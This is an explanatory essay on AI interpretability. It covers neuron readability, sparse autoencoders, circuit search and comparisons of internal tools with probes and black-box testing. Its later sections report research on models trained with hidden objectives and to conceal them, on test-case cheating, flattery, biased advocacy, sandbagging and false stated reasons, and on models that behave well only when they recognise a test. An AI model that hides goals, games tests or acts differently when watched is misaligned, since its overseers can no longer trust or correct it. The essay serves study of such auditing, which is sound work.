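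*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends making this a general rule. Researchers would state the alternative explanations, test their own explanation against them and report how uncertain the result is, as statisticians do when they estimate a quantity from data.

The most direct test is to try a method on a network whose mechanism is already known. The pictures with two objects came close, because the researchers knew which object determined the answer, though not how the network recognized it. The experiments that slipped hints into a model's questions had a similar advantage. Heap and colleagues also created artificial data from a known set of features, and SAEs recovered those features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. But someone studying a real language model does not know the true features, so they cannot use them to find the right range.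 A planted mechanism may also be simpler than one a network learns by itself, so a method that passes the test could still fail on a commercial model.

None of these tests has an agreed passing score. Barez and colleagues propose that researchers report on five qualities, including whether a finding survives a change of random seed (the number that determines the random choices in an analysis) and whether people can use the explanation. They admit that their measures are not the only correct ones, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that running all the tests on a large model could be too expensive. They also list several shared sets of tests, including MIB, which has standard tasks for checking proposed circuits.

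To settle whether a method finds true explanations, researchers would have to agree in advance on tests that false explanations fail. An examiner could build or train networks with known mechanisms, write one true explanation and several false ones for each, and check whether the method rates the true one above the false ones. Denamganaï's experiment with slightly falsified descriptions was a small test of this kind. The examiner would also have to choose false explanations that are close to the truth and inputs that expose the difference. If a test of the loan network included only applicants with one problem or none, the false explanation "exactly one problem" would pass again.

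## How much of a network can be explained, and whether all of it could be

An accurate explanation of a network can cover very little of it. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in language models. Others replied that researchers still understand almost nothing of the best models. The two sides disagree about some of the evidence and about what to count.

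### Ways to measure coverage

The simplest measure is the share of neurons (single units in the network's hidden layers) that a researcher can label. Suppose a researcher has correctly labeled 950 of a network's 1,000 neurons. If the network's refusals of harmful requests depend on the other 50, the researcher cannot explain any of those refusals, even though 95% of the neurons are labeled.

Another measure is the share of the variation in the activations that a set of features can reconstruct. Suppose the topic of a text accounts for 99% of the variation in one layer, and the remaining 1% depends on whether the model is about to refuse. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that captured only the topic would score 99% but miss the part that determined whether the user got an answer.

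A researcher can also put the explanation in place of part of the network and see how well the network still predicts text. Researchers often report the result as the share of the loss that the explanation recovers:

loss recovered = (loss without the part − loss with the explanation in its place) ÷ (loss without the part − normal loss)

If a network's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when a layer is removed, and falls to 2.4 when the explanation is substituted for that layer, the score is 7.6 ÷ 8.0, or 95%. This score makes the explanation look better than it is, because a network missing a whole layer is nearly useless and almost any substitute would improve it. The remaining gap of 0.4 could be the difference between a good language model and a much weaker one.

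The share of prompts that researchers can trace, such as the quarter Anthropic reported, is closer to what most users want to know. But it depends on which prompts the researchers choose and what they accept as a satisfactory explanation. An attribution graph can also make one step of an answer clear and leave the others obscure.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

SAEs show how much these measures can differ. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activations. The same year, OpenAI built an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

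Some of the missing variation may be noise that has no effect on the output, and some may consist of rare features. If a feature appears once in every billion tokens, it appears only ten times in an SAE's training data of ten billion tokens, and adding a dictionary entry for it would hardly reduce the loss. This matters for safety because a dangerous behavior may also be rare. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah's suggestion that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter."

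Neurons don't have this problem, since they are parts of the original network and don't need to be rebuilt. But most neurons seemed impossible to interpret, which is why researchers turned to SAEs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model, even by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic researchers rated how interpretable the neurons in a small model were on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0.

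### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google developed in 2014. The neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and in 2020 Olah, Cammarata and others presented it as an example of a polysemantic neuron. Researchers usually explained such neurons by superposition, in which a network stores features so that they overlap.

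Cammarata now thinks he and his colleagues missed that cats and cars share a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The Hindustan Times adds that it responds to foxes but not to the face of a dobermann. These examples support the V-shape explanation better than more pictures of cats and cars would, because they separate the shape from those objects.

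Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common. This claim is more modest than saying the neuron detects any V. It also means that the count of clean neurons depends partly on judgment, because one person may see a single concept where another sees two related ones.

Some neurons respond to things that have no visible feature in common. Cammarata explains many of these by "recursive generalization," in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to more things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and eventually "do it yourself," which does not contain "iy." Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the things it detects are unrelated, even though each step made sense.

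Other neurons may look confusing because the researcher has not understood the input. In one example from the essay, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random strings in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found more words containing "pr."

Cammarata's most useful evidence is an experiment on which the two theories predict different results. If superposition were the main cause of polysemantic neurons, neurons in smaller networks should combine more unrelated things. He trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. The smaller ones had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. He attributes the unreadable last layer of the original network to its design. After ordinary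 improvements to the network, with its size and training data unchanged, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer.

### Ninety percent of what?

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2% to 4%. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. For example, a neuron might activate positively for boats and negatively for taxes, and the rest of the network could respond differently to each. Cammarata would count this as two poles with one job each, but a critic who counted whole neurons could call it polysemantic. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole.

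The percentage also depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against relying on the precise number and says he kept it because early readers wanted at least a rough figure.

Zvi points out that the 90% and the 1.7% from 2023, which many people compared, come from different models. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the improvement, but a change in standards can explain some of it. In 2023 the researchers scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict the neuron's activations,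 which is a more demanding test than deciding whether a neuron has one main meaning.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Goodfire benefits if people believe that networks are readable. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but it makes confirmation by outsiders especially valuable.

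### Why some researchers think they understand almost nothing

Neel Nanda, who analyzed the network that adds by rotation and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but not "a significant update to the big picture of interpretability." IBTimes UK reports that he thinks it defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, Newsroom America also reports.

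Hilton's number is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it can be consistent with Cammarata's. Suppose a researcher has labeled 900 of a network's 1,000 neurons and worked out how 45 of the 499,500 pairs of neurons interact. The researcher has then labeled 90% of the neurons but explained less than 0.01% of the interactions. Hilton may not have calculated his figure this way, but the example shows why labeling a network's neurons is not enough to explain the network.

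Nanda made a similar point with a deliberately silly example. A neuron that recognizes pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. Both labels would be correct, but nobody could guess the plan from either label. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Combinations can matter even in a tiny network with no superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a network may have enough neurons for all its features and still spread each one over several neurons. For example, a network with two neurons could represent two features in these directions:

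French = (0.71, 0.71)

poetry = (0.71, −0.71)

For a French news article, the activations are (0.71, 0.71). Multiplying them by the numbers for French and adding the results gives about 1, and doing the same for poetry gives 0. The features do not interfere, even though both neurons respond to both of them. This supports Cammarata's view that a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. But it also shows the weakness of studying neurons one at a time, since the network distinguishes French from poetry by whether the two activations have the same sign.

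There is evidence that this happens in at least one real network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reply that the result is due to its design. The result is a reason not to assume that neurons are always the right parts to study, but it is weak evidence about language models built in 2026.

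### Later tests of individual neurons

On November 10, Goodfire published the technical results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another public language model. The paper replaces some of Cammarata's judgments with measurements, but it is not an independent check because he is one of its five authors.

The team first tested whether weak activations matter by removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's main layers each time it processed text. The loss rose by only 2.9%. This leaves much less to explain, because the strong activations account for most of the model's performance and are also the easiest to describe. However, the loss is an average over ordinary text, so a rare ability could depend on weak activations without affecting the loss much.

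AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each one. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy because most random passages have nothing to do with any given neuron. The 95% accuracy is also less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the predictions are 95% accurate both when it fires and when it does not. In 10,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in six would be right.

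In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and all of that increase was repairable, the simulation would bring the loss back to about 2.003. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain much of what a single neuron does. It does not show what would happen if the researchers simulated all the neurons together, because small errors in one layer would then affect the activations in the next.

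Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim that most neurons have one important use and the rest have only a few.

These results may depend on the texts the team used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) suggests trying prompts unlike ordinary documents, such as gibberish, new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A description that works for newspaper articles but not for jailbreaks would fail where people most need it. The author also proposes comparing each explanation with what someone could have predicted just by reading the prompt.

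A partly independent check came from Anthropic's fellowship program. Most researchers label a neuron by what activates it, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a public model from Meta, is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes the word "John" both times, but an automatic description of when it is active did not mention John. Some of the apparent mixing of unrelated subjects in neurons therefore comes from looking only at what activates them and not at which words they promote.

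Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. No single neuron contained the fact, but researchers could still read it because the neurons mostly represented related concepts. This resembles Baldi's remark about the digits of a phone number in the brain, with the encouraging difference that researchers can now look up many of the connections.

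### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons are readable, researchers may be able to trace circuits through them directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with grammar. Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is," and "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has." The researchers measured the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs.

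To decide which neurons belong in the circuit, they compared pairs of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent" and gave each neuron a score:

score = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

Here v and v′ are the neuron's activations for the original and altered sentences. The gradient, ∂m/∂v, estimates how much the verb scores depend on the neuron. If the activation is 3 for the plural and 1 for the singular, and the gradient is 0.4, the neuron scores 0.8. The researchers calculated the gradients on a simplified version of the model, with certain steps held fixed, but tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

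They kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average activations. They then calculated two numbers, which are close relatives of the sufficiency and necessity that Barez and colleagues recommend:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) ÷ (normal m − m with no neurons)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no neurons) ÷ (normal m − m with no neurons)

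"No neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average value. Suppose m is 4 for the full network and 0 with no neurons. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and everything except the circuit gives 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the network should be unable to do the task without it.

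About 200 neurons, out of about 460,000 for each token, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Earlier researchers had found that circuits of neurons needed far more parts than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues showed that much of this difference arose because the earlier work looked at each layer's combined output instead of its separate neurons, and used a less accurate scoring method. When they changed both, neurons did as well as SAE features and left no unexplained error.

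The team also repeated Anthropic's experiment with cities, states and capitals. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. Similar steps appeared with two different methods, in models from two companies, so they are less likely to be artifacts of either method.

The grammar circuits cover very little of the model's behavior. The sentences followed fixed templates, and the measure shows only whether the model favors one form of a verb over another, not why it predicts that verb. The count also excludes the attention layers, which kept working and carried information about "parents" to the position where the model predicts the verb. Explaining the whole model would require similar work on an unknown number of other tasks, and an account of how their circuits affect each other.

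### Why searching a network can be hard

Even if every part is readable, finding the right combination of parts may take too long. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads. A circuit can include or leave out each one, so the number of possible circuits is

2¹⁴⁴ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁴³

A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

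A search can be easy even when the number of possibilities is huge. There are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways to order 100 names, but a computer can alphabetize them almost instantly because it doesn't have to consider most of the orders. In 2024, Federico Adolfi and colleagues studied whether similar shortcuts exist for finding circuits in simple layered networks. They proved that many versions of the problem, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behavior, are NP-hard or harder. Some remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

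A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for thousands of well-known problems in scheduling, logic and route planning. People have looked for such methods for decades without success, and most computer scientists doubt they exist.

Verification, which means proving that a network never does a certain thing, is hard for the same reason. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so it is among the NP-hard problems whose solutions are easy to check. A loan network can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose it has one unit for each of the bank's conditions, and one condition is that the applicant must have a job, a guarantor or savings. The unit calculates

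flag = max(0, 1 − job − guarantor − savings)

where each item is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no." The flag is 1 if the applicant has none of the three, and 0 otherwise. Other conditions can require a "no," in which case the formula uses 1 − job instead of job, for example. The network's output is

approval = max(0, 1 − sum of all flags)

which is 1 only if the applicant meets every condition.

Now suppose a regulator wants to know whether the network would approve anyone at all. With 60 yes-or-no questions, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible applications. Deciding whether any of them meets all the conditions is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. The regulator may be unable to answer this question even though every unit in the network has a clear and correct label. Readable neurons therefore do not guarantee that anyone can predict what a network will never do.

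These results apply to methods that have to work on every possible network, so they do not rule out success on the networks people actually train. Katz's team used its own method to check 45 experimental networks, each with 300 hidden units, designed to prevent aircraft collisions. The team proved some safety properties and found cases in which others failed, although the program sometimes ran out of time. Commercial language models are vastly larger, and the properties people care about, such as honesty, are much harder to define than an aircraft's position.

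Researchers can also accept a circuit that isn't the smallest possible. In GPT-2 small, a computer could remove one attention head at a time, put it back if the behavior changed, and continue until no single head could be removed without changing the behavior. This would take at most 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 tests. The resulting circuit might be larger than necessary, and where two heads do the same job, the computer would probably discard one of them. Arora and colleagues' method is faster because it ranks all the neurons at once instead of searching through combinations. Computational hardness therefore limits what researchers can guarantee about the circuits they find, but it doesn't prevent them from finding circuits in practice.

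### Why a readable explanation leaves something out

Some systems have explanations that are both short and complete. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, describe an imaginary clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day:

score = 1.0 × abnormal heart tracing + 1.0 × raised troponin + 0.5 × over 65 − 1.0 × clear non-cardiac cause

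Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Each item is 1 or 0, and a patient with a score of at least 2 gets the appointment. There are only 16 possible combinations, and the formula gives the decision for every one.

Nearly all possible rules are too complicated to explain completely on one page, whatever language the explainer uses. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and a rule can assign "yes" or "no" to each, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. A page of 3,000 characters, with 100 characters to choose from, can contain at most about 2^20,000 different texts, which is far fewer than the number of rules.

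This argument is weaker than it may seem, because training does not choose a rule at random. A table of answers for the modular addition network would have 12,769 entries, but Nanda and colleagues could describe the network's method with a few lines of trigonometry. Networks often generalize well because they have learned such regularities, which may have short explanations.

Facts are harder to compress than the rules of addition, because unrelated facts, such as the capital of Texas and the author of the fourth Gospel, have to be listed one by one. If a model has stored a million such facts and each takes ten words to state, a complete account of them needs about ten million words, the length of a hundred novels. A person could read that in a few months, which is too slow for deciding whether to trust an answer.

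The same goes for a dictionary of neurons. At 20 words per neuron, a dictionary of Llama 3.1 8B's 460,000 neurons would have about nine million words, and someone reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would finish it in about 15 weeks. Checking all of the roughly 100 billion pairs of neurons, at one second per pair, would take more than 3,000 years, and pairs are only the simplest combinations. A computer could do much of this work, but it would have to summarize the results before a person could use them.

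Any summary reflects someone's choice of what to leave out. Pafla and colleagues argue that researchers who compress a model into features, circuits or graphs have to impose their own abstractions, which users may mistake for the model's concepts. Both descriptions of the cat-and-car neuron leave something out. "Cats and cars" described it in terms of objects that people have names for, but hid the V shape. "V shape" is shorter and more general, but omits that the neuron does detect cats and cars.

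Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, said in October 2024 that he did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although they might find interesting clues. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports that he hopes instead to break the process by which AI reaches its answers into parts that people can interpret. The mathematics rules out a short and complete explanation for networks in general, but it does not settle whether he is right about trained networks. Anyone who wants a short explanation therefore has to choose a question for it to answer. Arora and colleagues could do this because they knew they wanted to study verbs. A safety engineer looking for a behavior that nobody has seen yet does not know which neurons, or which of the 100 billion pairs, an explanation can safely omit.

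## Whether explanations add anything to testing

A partial explanation could still help a safety engineer if it revealed a fault that tests had missed or made a known fault easier to repair. Supporters of training and testing doubt that this happens often. Some of their best evidence comes from interpretability researchers who compared their own tools with simpler ones.

### Detecting harmful requests

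In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on their search for a practical use for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with a jailbreak, and compared SAE features with a linear probe trained on labeled examples.

The team expected the SAEs to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe can use every number in a layer's activations, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A detector limited to a few features seemed more likely to capture the harmful intent itself. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which included new jailbreaks.

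The probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUC of about 0.999, and the best single SAE feature did worse. Detectors that combined several features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but did worse than the probe on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. One reason is that an SAE loses information when it rebuilds activations. A probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts.

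The SAEs did help the team find mistakes in its data. Some features responded to differences in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. The probe might otherwise have learned them too, so its score may partly reflect the SAEs' help. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could uncover similar problems. Their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers compared them with a strong simple method.

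A probe also needs access to activations, so its success does not support testing from the outside, but nobody has to understand the probe to use it. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who debated the results with the DeepMind team, argues that a probe used only as a detector should not count as interpretability. On that view, the experiment shows that access to a network's internals can be useful without an explanation of them. Marks also doubted that even a perfect SAE would beat a probe at this task, since a detector that uses fewer concepts does not necessarily work better on new data. That is a fair defense of SAEs as descriptions of a network, but a company trying to catch harmful requests would still choose the probe.

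### Steering a model's answers

Researchers can also use a feature to steer a model, by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with simply asking the model for what they wanted. They tried to make two small Gemma models include each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was

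score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any of the three was 0. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A method therefore could not score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question. In a separate test, the researchers measured how well each method detected the concepts in text.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
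| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from bad feature labels. When the researchers used labeled examples to choose the feature for each concept, the AUC rose to 0.917, about the same as counting words, but steering did not improve.

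In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved steering by labeling SAE features with the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The features then came close to LoRA but still trailed prompting. The researchers removed features that showed little sign of affecting the output, then kept only the best-matching pairs of features and labels. Their result therefore shows how well a good feature can steer, but an SAE may not contain one for the concept a user needs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. Heap's team had recovered almost all the features in its own artificial data, so the share seems to depend heavily on the setup.

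Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting has an advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Ordinary users have the same advantage, so the comparison is fair for them. It is less relevant to a safety researcher who suspects that a model is hiding something, because that model may not follow an instruction to stop.

### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

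Explanations do not necessarily help people who have to act on a model's advice. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model calculated its predictions, and others saw only the predictions. People who saw a simple formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not make better use of its advice. Seeing the calculation also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

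The same year, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on law school admission questions and on whether reviews were positive or negative. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each could have corrected some of the other's mistakes. The advice improved people's decisions, but explanations did not improve them further. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

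These findings are less encouraging than DARPA's, which suggested that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The difference may depend on whether people can judge the evidence in an explanation. Anyone can see that a copyright tag is a bad reason to call an animal a horse. But when an AI highlights a phrase in a difficult legal argument, people who can tell whether the phrase matters might not need the AI's advice.

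Several studies from 2026 use AI agents instead of human users. An agent can repeat an investigation many times, with and without a particular tool, which is impractical with people. But the results show only whether the tool helps an agent, and a person might use the same information better or worse.

### Searching for a planted objective

The best-known evidence that looking inside a model helps comes from an exercise that Marks and his colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the reward models used for training, and then trained it not to reveal this. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model. Three had the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts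 and did not find the objective.

Access clearly mattered, but the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show how much the weights contributed. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning rather than the same words, was a good alternative to SAEs in this exercise. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had realized. A developer could therefore have discovered much of the same thing by reading its own data carefully.

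One model is also too few to compare tools, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess, then gave an AI agent different sets of tools and had it investigate each model 16 times with each set. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

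The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with its best tool, which did not use the model's internals. With this tool, a second language model wrote the beginnings of many different documents, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This could expose things the model had learned to hide in conversation.

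Tools that used a model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly worse. In one case, the agent used SAE features related to AI regulation to discover that a model was biased against such regulation. It found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it, but two of the tools that did not use the internals led to success in 15 of 16.

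The agent sometimes had the right evidence and did not use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for cheating. The agent was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, so a better agent might get more from the same tools.

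Testing from the outside can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 exercise, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on ability tests. *How to train your model organism* (October 2026) studied medical models with planted biases and found that the value of internal tools depended on the bias. All three tools helped an agent find racial bias, but steering made the agent worse at finding age bias. When testing from the outside, the agent was much better at catching models that tended to mention the bias in their own words.

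### When a model gives a false reason

A tool that inspects a model's internals may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding in advance whether each model would give a true reason, a false one or none. They fine-tuned 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, each using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten facts. Some learned to state the real rule, some to state a rule based on irrelevant facts, and the rest received no training in giving reasons.

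Each AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Some agents also saw either the model's stated reasons or the output of one internal tool for the same ten cases. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra information | Model trained to give true reasons | Model not trained to give reasons | Model trained to give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
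| The model's stated reason | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based method | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were true. When they weren't, relevance patching improved predictions by about four or five percentage points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The advantage of relevance patching grew to about ten points when the agent saw only three decisions and shrank when it saw more, so internal evidence is most useful when few tests are available.

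Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), that the tool's output adds about the model's next decision for someone who already has the examples, the stated reason and the new case. If I is 0, the tool cannot help. If I is 0.02, it can improve accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

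The SAEs seem to have failed because they mostly described the facts the model was given rather than the ones it used. If a car is red, a feature for "red" may be active whether or not color affects the decision. Gradients measure how the decision would change if the input changed, which is closer to what the agent needed to know. The rules were artificial and the models had only 2 billion weights, so the ranking of tools may not apply to commercial models. The task was also easier than a real investigation, because the agent was given a list of ten facts that might matter.

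### Faults that nobody planted

Tests on planted behavior may make tools that examine a model's internals look better than they are, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces in activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied mistakes and other odd behavior that models had acquired in ordinary training.

In one example, the model Gemma 3 27B usually gave the wrong range when explaining a short program that produced random whole numbers from 2 to 11. An AI investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the program had misled the model. When it replaced them with "a" and "b," wrong answers fell from 26 out of 30 to 1 out of 30. The investigator found and confirmed this explanation entirely through testing.

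The researchers collected many such experiments and asked a different AI agent to predict their results. The agent saw the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would affect the behavior. It could also consult activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs. None of these tools improved its predictions. This held for agents based on models from three companies.

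The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but the autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. The researchers did not let the agent change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. The results are therefore evidence against reading activations, but not against methods such as activation patching.

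Karvonen and colleagues also examined the claim that these tools are good at suggesting explanations, even if other methods have to confirm them. In each of four published examples, including the Claude model that answered in Russian because of faulty training data, they found that a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behavior. This weakens the claim but does not refute it, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, and an investigator with several plausible guesses still benefits from a tool that points to the right one.

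### Models that recognize tests

All these comparisons use behavior that a test can reveal. Testing has a more basic problem if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of tests. In 10,000 tests, it will behave as it does in real use only about 100 times. The chance that it misbehaves in none of those 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the usual calculation would put the failure rate below 3 in 10,000, when it is really 1 in 100.

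Testers can count the times a model writes in its reasoning that it thinks it is being tested, but not the times it recognizes a test without writing so. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for this unspoken recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, and described the work in the models' 2025 and 2026 system cards (reports published with new models). Nobody knows whether the models did recognize a test in these cases, and Anthropic presented most of the examples with warnings about how far to trust the tools. The warnings are justified, since similar tools did not help the agent even with questions whose answers the researchers could check.

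Steering allows a stronger check than reading activations. A researcher can record a model's average activations on obvious tests and on prompts that resemble real use, then subtract one average from the other to find a direction associated with being tested. The researcher then repeats a safety test with this direction suppressed. If the model misbehaves more often, and suppressing random directions doesn't have the same effect, its good behavior may have depended on recognizing the test.

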